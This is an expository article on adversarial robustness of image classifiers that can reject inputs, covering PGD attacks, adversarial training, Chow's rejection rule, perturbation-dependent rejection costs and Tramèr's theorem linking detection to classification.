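# Robust classifiers that can reject inputs, and how the cost of rejection changes their design

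## What is a classifier that can reject inputs, and what can an attacker do to it?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A selective classifier can also reject the input and give no class, an output written as ⊥ in the literature. This is useful because a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. If a mail scanner rejects an illegible postcode, the letter goes to a clerk, but if it guesses, the letter may go to the wrong town. Rejection seems even more useful when an attacker chooses inputs to make the classifier give wrong answers. But the attacker can also choose inputs to make the classifier reject them, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

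Most of the classifiers in this field are neural networks that label images. The network computes a score for every class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns the scores into class probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax class probabilities are positive and sum to one. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A threshold on confidence is enough to make a selective classifier, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines as a model that answers when its confidence is high enough and rejects otherwise. The class probabilities are only estimates, and the softmax formula does not guarantee that a network with a confidence of 0.9 is right nine times in ten.

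### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a clean input (one that no attacker has touched) that makes the classifier give a wrong class. The size of the change is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, and the images within ε of the clean one form a ball around it.

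Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, or 3,072 numbers in all. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the attacker's budget for these images at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and at 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ budget therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value at once by up to 8 of those 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker could shift a single colour value by half its range, or all of them by little more than two steps each.

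The budgets are this tight so that a person would still judge the original label correct for the perturbed image. Croce and colleagues concede that this kind of robustness is necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker may well rotate, recolour or cover things instead.

The attacker needs a search method to find a perturbation that works. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to the field. PGD assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network completely, and requires a loss L, a number that grows as the network's probability for the true class y falls. The attack runs as follows.

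1. Start from a random point in the ball around the clean image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball. For the ℓ∞ norm this is simple clipping: a value that has strayed further than ε from its original goes back to the edge. Values also have to stay between 0 and 1.
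5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

(The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs; going up the loss is the same as going down its negative.)

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training of the network. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on clean inputs small. Mądry and colleagues replace that with a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

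The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. The resulting network labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% when the attacker ran 20 steps of PGD against it. A network of the same family trained only on clean images reached 95.2% on clean images, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy.

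*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that minimises the loss on clean inputs plus a penalty on the difference between the predictions for a clean input and a perturbed one. A parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be adjusted.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the right class under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, and an attack gives only an upper bound, because an attack such as PGD can miss a harmful perturbation that exists. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two common causes of such misses: a badly chosen step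 size, and a loss whose gradient vanishes numerically when the network is very confident. To address them, the paper introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and one queries the network without using gradients. None needs tuning by hand. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

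*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the widely accepted protocol and surveys the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. That is much better than 45.8%, even allowing for the stronger test. But the network still misclassifies roughly one image in four, either as it is or after a change that a person would hardly notice. Since years of work on adversarial training still leave that many errors, researchers might ask whether the network could at least decline to answer on those images.

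AutoAttack alone cannot settle that question, because it was built to attack classifiers that never reject an input. Croce and colleagues also exclude from their leaderboard any model that runs an optimisation loop while classifying, as some rejection rules do. Selective classifiers therefore need their own attack objectives.

### Rejection when nobody attacks

Rejection was studied long before adversarial perturbations. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in a 1957 paper on character recognition and a second paper in 1970. Suppose a correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs a fixed amount c. Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost equal to the chance that this class is wrong, while rejecting always costs c. So the classifier should reject when the chance of error exceeds c, that is, when the largest class probability is below 1 − c.

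That is Chow's rule, and its proof is short. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) derives it by writing the total cost as an average over inputs and choosing the lower-cost action at each input separately. The paper's version applies to any loss and rejects an input whenever the expected loss is at least c. When the expected loss equals c, predicting and rejecting cost the same.

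As an example, let c = 0.2, so that the threshold on confidence is 0.8, and assume for now that the probabilities are accurate.

| Input | Largest class probability | Chance of error | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | answer | 0.05 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.18 | answer | 0.18 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | reject | 0.20 |

The rule's total expected cost is 0.43, compared with 0.68 for answering on all three inputs and 0.60 for rejecting all three. The rule answers on input B despite its 18% chance of error, because rejecting it would cost slightly more.

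*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) takes the cost of rejection, c, to lie between 0 and 1/2 for problems with two classes. The better of the two guesses is wrong at most half the time, so rejecting has no advantage over guessing when c is 1/2 or more. When c is 0, the classifier may as well reject everything.

Often nobody can specify c, in which case researchers describe a selective classifier by its coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. In the example, coverage is 2/3 and selective risk is (0.05 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.115. If c is lowered to 0.1, the classifier also rejects B, so coverage falls to 1/3 and selective risk to 0.05. Neither number means much without the other, since a classifier can usually achieve a very low selective risk by rejecting nearly everything.

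Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true class probabilities, but a network only estimates them. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks are markedly underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence. Applying Chow's rule directly to their estimates would therefore reject too many inputs.

Theorists have therefore looked for ways to learn the rejection decision instead of basing it on the classifier's confidence. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) distinguishes four formulations: thresholds on confidence, selective classification (which goes back to El-Yaniv and Wiener and is the source of coverage and selective risk), a separate rejection function trained beside the classifier, and an extra "reject" class with its own score. The loss that assigns 1 to an error and c to a rejection is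 intractable to minimise directly for most families of functions, so training has to use a more convenient surrogate loss, and success on the surrogate may not carry over to the original loss. Mao proves bounds showing that it does for several new families of surrogates. The bounds apply to the particular family of functions used in training, not just to an idealised learner with unlimited data, and they settle two questions that earlier papers had left open.

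Soen's method learns an idealised data distribution on which the classifier would do well, and rejects inputs that are rare under that distribution compared with the real one. One version of the method reproduces Chow's rule, while another, which learns an idealised joint distribution of inputs and labels, rejects less readily. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves a similar equivalence with Chow's rule for systems that pass the input to an expert.

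The theory is well developed for a fixed rejection cost and a fixed source of inputs. Mao's formulation also lets the cost vary from one input to the next. But the theory does not account for an attacker who alters inputs after training.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker facing an ordinary classifier has one aim, which is to make it output a wrong class. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to attack a selective classifier. In both, the attacker perturbs a clean input x, whose true class is y, within the budget. The attack produces an accepted wrong answer if the classifier accepts the perturbed input and labels it with a class other than y. It produces a forced rejection if the classifier rejects the perturbed input, although it would have labelled x correctly.

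Input B in the table has a confidence of 0.82, and the threshold is 0.8, so an attacker can force a rejection by lowering the largest probability by just over 0.02. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to raise a wrong class from at most 0.18 to at least 0.8. Without a rejection option, that class would only have to overtake the true one, which happens at about 0.5 or lower. The threshold therefore makes it harder to get a wrong answer accepted, but it also lets the attacker force a rejection, which is much easier for this input. An attack that aims for a wrong answer but raises the wrong class only to 0.7, for example, still causes a rejection.

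The higher bar may offer little protection to a network without adversarial training, because a tiny change to the image can shift the probabilities enough to clear it. Kato and colleagues note that slight perturbations can produce wrong predictions with high confidence. The rejection rule also depends on the input, so an attacker who knows the rule can change the image to avoid rejection. Kato and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who targets the classifier and the rejection function together, and treat one who ignores the rejection function as weaker.

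Forcing a classifier to reject an input can be an attack, even though the classifier avoids a wrong guess. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads traffic signs. An attacker slightly perturbs a "speed limit 60" sign and the classifier rejects it. The car may not know how to react, so a human has to step in and adjust the speed. If the perturbation was so slight that the classifier could have read the sign correctly, the rejection gained nothing, and the attacker has caused a denial of service and an unplanned handover to a driver who may be looking elsewhere. An attacker can do milder harm to the mail scanner by making it reject enough legible envelopes to overload the clerk.

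The two aims also conflict. Rejecting every input would prevent accepted wrong answers but make the classifier useless, while never rejecting would rule out forced rejections but leave the classifier exposed to every wrong answer the attacker can find. The right balance depends on the cost of a forced rejection, which Chen and colleagues argue should depend on how far the attacker had to move the input.

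## What should it cost to reject a perturbed input?

Before Chen and colleagues made the cost of rejection depend on the size of the perturbation, most research on robust classifiers gave rejecting a perturbed input either the same cost as misclassifying it or no cost at all. Each choice gives the defender an odd incentive.

### Full cost and no cost

Let f be a selective classifier, and let N(x, ε) be the ball of inputs within ε of the clean input x. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Standard robust error charges the full cost for a rejection:

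R(f) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x, ε) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

Standard robust error is one minus the robust accuracy. The rejection output ⊥ always differs from the true class y, so a rejection counts as a wrong answer. A rejection option therefore cannot lower this error, and a defender who cares only about standard robust error has no reason to reject anything. If the defender replaced every rejection with a guess, the correct outputs would stay correct, and some of the guesses might be correct too.

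Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a measure under which rejecting a perturbed input is free. This is the robust error with detection:

R_det(f) = average over (x, y) of [ the larger of 1{f(x) ≠ y} and max over x′ in N(x, ε) of 1{f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

An input now counts as an error if the classifier rejects or misclassifies the clean input, or if the attacker can find a point in the ball that the classifier accepts and misclassifies. Tramèr includes the condition on clean inputs because a classifier that rejects everything would otherwise make no errors.

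However, that condition protects only one point in each ball. A classifier could label every clean image correctly and reject every other image. Its robust error with detection would be zero, but changing one pixel of a clean image by one step would make it reject the image. Nobody can build exactly that classifier for unseen images, but a trained network can come close.

Chen and colleagues found such a case when they tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a 2020 method by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that trains a network to be less confident on perturbed images. They used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, which let the attacker change every pixel by up to 40% of its range. The CCAT network rejected only 1.82% of clean images and reached 75.50% robust accuracy with detection, while networks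 with ordinary adversarial training and a confidence threshold scored 0%. But for 99.30% of the test images, the CCAT network rejected at least one perturbation of size 0.02 or less, which is one twentieth of the attacker's budget and about five of the 255 steps between black and white.

Most of these rejections were avoidable. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture, with no rejection option, labelled 84.7% of the images correctly under attacks with a budget of 0.3, fifteen times 0.02. The 99.30% figure is a worst case, since an attacker has to search for the perturbation, and random noise of the same size might cause far fewer rejections. Still, anyone who wanted to disable a digit reader built on this network could do so with barely visible changes, and the attack would not increase the robust error with detection.

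### A fixed cost in between

Chow's rule suggests a compromise, which is to give every rejection the same cost c, whether or not the input has been perturbed. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) studies this for two-class problems, with labels +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x), rejects the input if the score lies between −ρ and ρ, and otherwise predicts the score's sign. The loss on an input is 1 if the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted, c if the attacker can only force a rejection, and 0 otherwise.

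If a linear classifier's weights have length 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of size γ changes the score by at most γ, so the attack shifts both thresholds by γ. Suppose ρ = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and the true class is +1. Without an attacker, the loss is 0 for scores above 0.3 and 1 for scores below −0.3. With the attacker, the loss is 0 only for scores above 0.4, and it is 1 for scores below −0.2. Between these two values the loss is c, the cost of rejection.

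A fixed cost would expose the weakness of the CCAT network, since every digit an attacker can get rejected adds c to the loss. But the cost would be the same whether the attacker had to change the pixels by five steps or by a hundred. Chen and colleagues think the cost should differ between these cases, because a heavily perturbed image may be too hard to label, and then rejection may be the best output.

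### A cost that falls with the size of the perturbation

They therefore replace the constant c with a rejection loss c(r), which gives the cost of rejecting an input that the attacker has moved by a distance r. It takes values from 0 to 1 and never increases as r grows. Two families of such functions appear in their work. The step loss charges the full cost up to a fraction α₀ of the budget and nothing beyond it:

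c(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

The ramp loss declines gradually, at a rate that depends on an exponent t:

c(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

With t = 1, the ramp is a straight line from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε. With larger values of t, the cost falls faster at first, so only rejections of small perturbations still have a high cost. The following table compares the cost of a rejection under each rule.

| Rule | r = 0 | r = 0.05ε | r = 0.25ε | r = 0.5ε | r = ε |
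|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free unless the input is clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed cost of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Step, α₀ = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0 |

The step loss includes both older answers as special cases. With α₀ = 1, rejecting any input within the perturbation budget incurs the full cost, and with α₀ = 0, rejection incurs a cost only when the input is clean.

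The total robust loss combines the cost of rejections with the cost of wrong answers:

L(f) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x, ε) of the larger of 1{f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} and 1{f(x′) = ⊥} · c(r) ], where r is the distance from x to x′

For each input, the attacker picks the perturbation that maximizes the loss. An accepted wrong answer has a loss of 1 at any distance, so an attacker who can get one gains nothing from forcing a rejection instead. An attacker who can only force a rejection uses the smallest perturbation that the classifier rejects, because c(r) is highest there. The loss on an input therefore depends on whether the ball contains an accepted wrong answer and, if not, on the distance to the nearest rejected point. For a classifier that never rejects, the total robust loss equals the standard robust error.

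### The robustness curve

The total robust loss depends on the choice of c(r), and different applications will need different choices. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a whole curve, from which anyone can later compute the loss for their own c(r). For each α between 0 and 1, the robust error with rejection is

s(α) = average over (x, y) of [ the larger of max over x′ in N(x, αε) of 1{f(x′) = ⊥} and max over x″ in N(x, ε) of 1{f(x″) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

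An input counts as an error if the classifier rejects at least one perturbation of size up to αε, or accepts and misclassifies one anywhere within the full budget ε. Rejecting a perturbation larger than αε is not an error. The robustness curve plots accuracy, 1 − s(α), against α, where s(α) is the error rate.

At α = 0, the only rejections that count as errors are those of clean inputs, so s(0) is the robust error with detection. At α = 1, every rejection counts as an error, so s(1) is the standard robust error. Raising α can only add errors, so s never decreases and the robustness curve never rises. The curve is flat for a classifier without rejection.

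On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, the CCAT network has a robust error of 24.5% at α = 0, which matches its 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. At α = 0.01, where rejections count as errors only for changes of up to about one step in brightness, the error is 25.2%. It reaches 99.4% at α = 0.05 and 100% at α = 0.1. Almost all of the increase occurs between one and five steps of brightness, and the error at α = 0 alone does not show it.

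### From the curve to the total robust loss

To derive the loss from the curve, Chen and colleagues sort the inputs by the worst outcome that the attacker can cause.

- The attacker can get a wrong answer accepted. The input costs 1.
- The attacker cannot get a wrong answer accepted, but the classifier rejects the clean input. The input costs c(0). Let p be the share of these inputs.
- The classifier labels the clean input correctly and never accepts a wrong answer in the ball, but it rejects some perturbation. The input costs c(r), where r is the distance to the nearest rejected point.

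All other inputs add nothing to the loss. The error s(0) includes both accepted wrong answers and rejected clean inputs, so accepted wrong answers add s(0) − p to the loss and rejected clean inputs add c(0) · p.

To find the cost of the remaining rejections, raise α from 0 to 1 in small steps. When α goes from a to b, the error rises by s(b) − s(a). This is the share of inputs whose nearest rejected perturbation lies between aε and bε, and each of them costs between c(bε) and c(aε). Adding up these costs over ever smaller steps gives an integral of c with respect to the changes in s, known as a Riemann–Stieltjes integral. The sum of all the parts is Lemma 2 of the paper:

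L = s(0) + (c(0) − 1) · p + ∫₀¹ c(αε) ds(α)

The lemma holds for any rejection loss that never increases, given a mild continuity condition on s. Lemma 1 is a simpler formula for rejection losses that are differentiable almost everywhere and satisfy c(0) = 1 and c(ε) = 0. Since c(0) = 1, the term with p disappears. Integration by parts then turns the integral into

c(ε) · s(1) − c(0) · s(0) − ∫₀¹ s(α) dc(αε)

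Here c(ε) = 0 removes the term with s(1), and −c(0) · s(0) cancels the s(0) at the front of Lemma 2. What remains is Lemma 1:

L = −∫₀¹ s(α) dc(αε)

The minus sign appears because c falls as α grows. The total robust loss is thus an average of the robust error s(α), weighted at each α by the drop in c at that point. The weights sum to 1 because c falls from 1 to 0. The rejection loss therefore determines which parts of the curve matter.

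The step loss drops only at α₀, so the total robust loss is just s(α₀). For the ramp the formula becomes

L = t ∫₀¹ s(α) (1 − α)^(t−1) dα

which for t = 1 is the area under s. For the CCAT network on MNIST at budget 0.4, this area is 0.977, compared with a robust error with detection of 0.245.

### A worked example

Suppose that on 40 of 100 test images, the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted. On another 20, the attacker can only force a rejection, and the nearest rejected point lies at exactly half the budget. On the remaining 40, the classifier gives the right class throughout the ball. The robust error s(α) is then 0.4 for α below 0.5 and 0.6 for α of 0.5 or more.

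With the step loss at α₀ = 0.1, the total robust loss is s(0.1) = 0.40, since rejections at half the budget add no loss. Under the ramp with t = 1, half of the weight lies on each side of 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. With t = 2, three quarters of the weight lies below 0.5, so the loss is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45. Counting image by image gives the same results, because each of the 20 rejections adds 0.5 when t = 1 and 0.25 when t = 2, which adds 10 and 5 respectively to the 40 wrong answers.

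A classifier that never rejects and has a robust error of 0.47 has a total robust loss of 0.47 for every choice of c(r). It beats the selective classifier when t = 1, loses to it when t = 2, and ties with it at t ≈ 1.5. It is hard to see how anyone could establish whether the true exponent for a road sign or an envelope is above or below 1.5.

Chen and colleagues say the step loss meets the conditions of Lemma 1, but with α₀ = 1 the cost is still 1 at r = ε, so it does not drop within the budget. The short formula then gives a loss of 0 instead of the correct value, s(1), which is 0.6 in the example.

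A fixed cost violates both conditions, so computing the loss requires knowing p as well as the curve. Suppose every rejection costs 0.2. The 40 wrong answers and 20 rejections then give a loss of 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44. If 10 of the 40 wrong answers were instead rejections of clean images, the curve would be the same, but the loss would be 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.36.

### Should the cost depend on size?

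The condition c(0) = 1 makes rejecting a clean input as bad as misclassifying it. This is clearly wrong for the mail scanner, since a clerk's time costs less than a lost letter. With a rejection cost of 1, Chow's rule would never reject. The definition of the total robust loss allows a lower c(0), and Lemma 2 covers that case, but the step and ramp losses both start at 1. A user for whom rejections do little harm could, for example, multiply the ramp by 0.2, as long as the evaluation also reports p.

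It is also doubtful that the cost falls as r grows. Chen and colleagues give rejection a cost because someone has to deal with the rejected input and because the classifier might have labelled it correctly. Only the chance of a correct label clearly depends on the size of the perturbation. A driver who takes over when the car rejects a speed sign does the same work whether the attacker changed the pixels by one step or by eight. If handling rejected inputs accounts for most of the cost, Shah and colleagues' fixed cost seems the better model. It already favours correct labels for slightly perturbed images, because a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs c.

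The best argument for a cost that falls as the perturbation grows is probably that small changes often occur without an attacker. Cameras add noise and software compresses images, so a classifier that rejects slightly altered images may turn away honest users. A large change is more likely to mean tampering, and the operator may want the system to stop and raise the alarm. This argument seems reasonable for MNIST at a budget of 0.4, where a large perturbation is easy to see. It is weaker for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where even the largest allowed perturbation is hard to notice.

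The deployed classifier receives the perturbed image without the clean one, so it does not observe r and cannot look up the cost of a rejection to apply Chow's rule. Two clean images can also lead to the same perturbed image. Suppose an image z lies at 0.1ε from a picture of a cat and at 0.9ε from a picture of a dog. Under the ramp with t = 1, rejecting z costs 0.9 if the attacker started from the cat and 0.1 if the attacker started from the dog. Labelling z "cat" costs 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the two pictures are equally common and no other perturbation within ε of either causes a larger loss, rejecting z and labelling it "cat" have the same total cost of 1. With t = 2, the total for rejecting drops to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the classifier should reject. The evaluator has the clean images and can compute these costs, but the classifier must treat z the same way in both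 cases. Chen and colleagues make the problem harder by assuming that the designer does not know c(r) during training, so the same classifier has to do well under a range of rejection losses.

Measuring r relative to the budget also makes the cost of a rejection depend on how strong an attacker the evaluator assumes, even when the image and the person handling the rejection are the same. Under the ramp with t = 1, rejecting an image that the attacker has changed by 4/255 costs 0.50 if the budget is 8/255 and 0.75 if it is 16/255. Someone who knows the real cost of rejections would do better to measure r in absolute units and use the same c(r) for every budget.

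A norm also doesn't always measure what matters about a change. Tramèr points to a published MNIST detector that was evaluated with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, although the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class is much smaller. An attacker with that budget can turn a clean 3 into a clean 8. A rejection loss that falls with perturbation size would then assign a small loss to rejecting the 8 as a perturbed 3, but the full loss to rejecting the same image as a clean 8. Norms also don't suit adversarial patches, which can change one region of an image by any amount. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and Tramèr notes that this is not a true distance because it violates the triangle inequality. One could still define a rejection loss that falls with the area of the patch, but proofs that rely on the triangle inequality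 would no longer apply.

The cost may also depend on the input. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest a rejection loss c(r, x) as future work. Rejecting a stop sign is presumably worse than rejecting a car park sign, even if the attacker changed both by the same amount. The cost also depends on who handles the rejection, since an alert driver can read the sign sooner than a distracted one. And it can depend on how many other inputs the classifier rejects. The total robust loss scores each input separately and then averages, so it cannot represent an attack that overloads the mail scanner's clerk with rejections.

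These objections don't apply to the robustness curve as a measurement, because it doesn't depend on a choice of c(r). If one classifier has a lower robust error than another at every α, it also has a lower total robust loss under every rejection loss that meets the conditions of Lemma 1, because the weights are never negative. The choice of c(r) decides which classifier is better only when the curves cross, as in the worked example, and someone who knows what a rejection costs in the application has to make that choice.

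## How much robustness can rejection add in principle?

Suppose that two clean images of different classes lie a distance D apart. A classifier without rejection can correctly classify every image within ε of either one only if D is greater than 2ε, because otherwise the two balls of radius ε overlap. If rejecting a perturbed image carries no penalty, a selective classifier can label the two clean images correctly and reject every image between them. The attacker then succeeds only by turning one clean image into the other, so D must only be greater than ε. Rejection without a penalty therefore doubles the perturbation size that a classifier can withstand at a given distance between the classes.

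Tramèr proved that the same factor of two holds in general. Any selective classifier robust at budget ε can be converted into an ordinary classifier robust at ε/2, and vice versa. Both conversions are too slow to run exactly on real networks, but neither needs extra training data. Tramèr measures the selective classifier by its robust error with detection, so the attacker gains nothing by forcing a rejection.

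### From a selective classifier to an ordinary one

Let g be a selective classifier whose robust error with detection at budget ε is β. From g, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier h that handles an input z as follows.

1. Run g on z. If g accepts z, output the class that g gives.
2. If g rejects z, search for a point within ε/2 of z that g accepts, and output the class that g gives to that point.
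3. If there is no such point, output a random class.

The theorem bounds the standard robust error of h at budget ε/2 by β. The proof starts with a clean input x of class y on which g makes no error, meaning that g labels x correctly and either labels every point within ε of x as y or rejects it. The attacker then moves x to some z at most ε/2 away.

If g accepts z, it gives z the class y, because z lies within ε of x. If g rejects z, the search in step 2 always succeeds, because g accepts x and x lies within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different accepted point w first, but by the triangle inequality w lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so g gives w the class y as well. Thus h outputs y in every case, and it can fail only on inputs where g also fails, whose share is β.

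The clean error of h is also no higher than that of g, since h copies g whenever g accepts. The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the symmetry of distance, so it holds for every metric.

Step 2 makes h slow. For a CIFAR-10 image, h would have to search a ball in 3,072 dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts, and the accepted region can have almost any shape. An exhaustive search is infeasible, and a gradient-based search may miss points that exist.

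Even so, the theorem extends some known limits on ordinary classifiers to selective ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved that on certain tasks every classifier with a low clean error must have a high robust error, no matter how much computation it uses. If this limit holds for ordinary classifiers at budget ε, it also holds for selective classifiers at budget 2ε, because otherwise the construction would turn a selective classifier into an ordinary one that cannot exist. (Tramèr's paper gives the budget for selective classifiers as ε/2, which seems to be a slip, since the theorem only supports 2ε.) Results showing that robust classifiers need more training data also carry over, but results showing that they are hard to compute do not, because h is itself hard to compute.

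### The link to error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the construction of h from g to a method in coding theory. An error-correcting code protects a message by sending a longer string, called a codeword. A simple code sends 000 for the bit 0 and 111 for the bit 1. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the result is not a codeword, so the receiver can detect the error.

To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, a method called minimum-distance decoding. This works after one flip, since 010 is one flip away from 000 and two away from 111. It fails after two flips, because 000 becomes, for example, 011, which the receiver decodes as 1. So the code detects two errors but corrects only one. In general, if a code detects up to k errors, its codewords are more than k flips apart, so balls of radius k/2 around them do not overlap and the receiver can correct up to k/2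 errors.

In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to codewords and perturbed images to noisy strings. Rejecting an image corresponds to detecting an error, and labelling it correctly corresponds to correcting one. The receiver of a code has the full list of codewords, but nobody has a list of all clean images, so h searches for any image that g accepts rather than for the original. This is enough because h only has to find the original image's class, not reconstruct the image.

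### From an ordinary classifier to a selective one

For the reverse direction, let h be an ordinary classifier with standard robust error β at budget ε/2. The selective classifier g searches within ε/2 of its input z for a point that h classifies differently from z. It rejects z if such a point exists and outputs h(z) otherwise. Tramèr proves that the clean error of g and its robust error with detection at budget ε are both at most β.

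Take a clean input x of class y, and suppose that h assigns y to every point within ε/2 of x. Then g accepts x and labels it y. Now suppose that an attacker moves x to a point z within ε of x, and that g accepts z. Then h must assign the same class to every point within ε/2 of z. The midpoint of x and z is within ε/2 of both, so its class under h is y and is also the class of z. Therefore g labels z correctly as y, and the attack fails.

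Tramèr states this theorem for every metric too, but the proof depends on x and z having a midpoint. The theorem holds for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms because the midpoint in a normed space is the average, (x + z)/2, and the average of two images with values from 0 to 1 is again such an image. Other metric spaces may have no midpoints, and then the theorem can fail. Suppose the only possible inputs are the bits 0 and 1, which belong to different classes and are at distance 1. A classifier that labels both correctly is robust at budget 1/2, since an attacker with that budget can't change either input. At budget 1 the attacker can turn either input into the other, so no selective classifier can be robust on both.

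Building h from g does not lower clean accuracy, but building g from h lowers it to the robust accuracy of h, because g rejects every clean input that h labels correctly but not robustly. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack found every harmful perturbation, the construction would turn this network into a selective classifier with 75.28% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, but it would also reject the 18.3% of clean images that the network labels correctly but not robustly.

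### How much is a factor of two worth?

Tramèr concludes that a rejection option helps robustness little, if at all. Whether that is fair depends on how quickly robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, he measured an adversarially trained classifier by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) at several ℓ2 budgets. Its robust accuracy was 66% at 0.85, 36% at 1.35, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0.

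At a budget of 1.7, this classifier's robust accuracy without rejection must therefore be between 10% and 30%. The slow selective classifier built from it would reach 66%, the classifier's robust accuracy at half that budget, which is a gain of at least 36 percentage points. In the ℓ∞ norm, the robust accuracy was 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so rejection could add at most 20 points at the usual budget of 8/255.

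These figures come from attacks, so the true values could be lower. The gains also assume that rejections forced by an attacker carry no penalty, and that users accept a clean accuracy of 66% or 79%. Under those assumptions rejection can help a great deal, but robust accuracy with detection at a given perturbation budget can't exceed the best an ordinary classifier could achieve at half that budget with unlimited computing time.

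### An audit of 14 published detectors

Tramèr used that ceiling to test the claims of 14 published detectors, the papers' term for selective classifiers that aim to reject adversarial inputs. He compared each claimed robust accuracy at budget ε with the best known robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier at ε/2. If a claim is correct, there is a slow ordinary classifier whose robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high, so a claim far above the best known figure would amount to a breakthrough in ordinary robust classification.

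Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so he usually had to estimate it by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the share of clean inputs the classifier gets wrong, the share of clean inputs the detector rejects, and the share of attacks the detector fails to reject. For a detector by Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) on CIFAR-10, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which gives a claimed robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. This is a lower bound because adding the rates may count some inputs twice.

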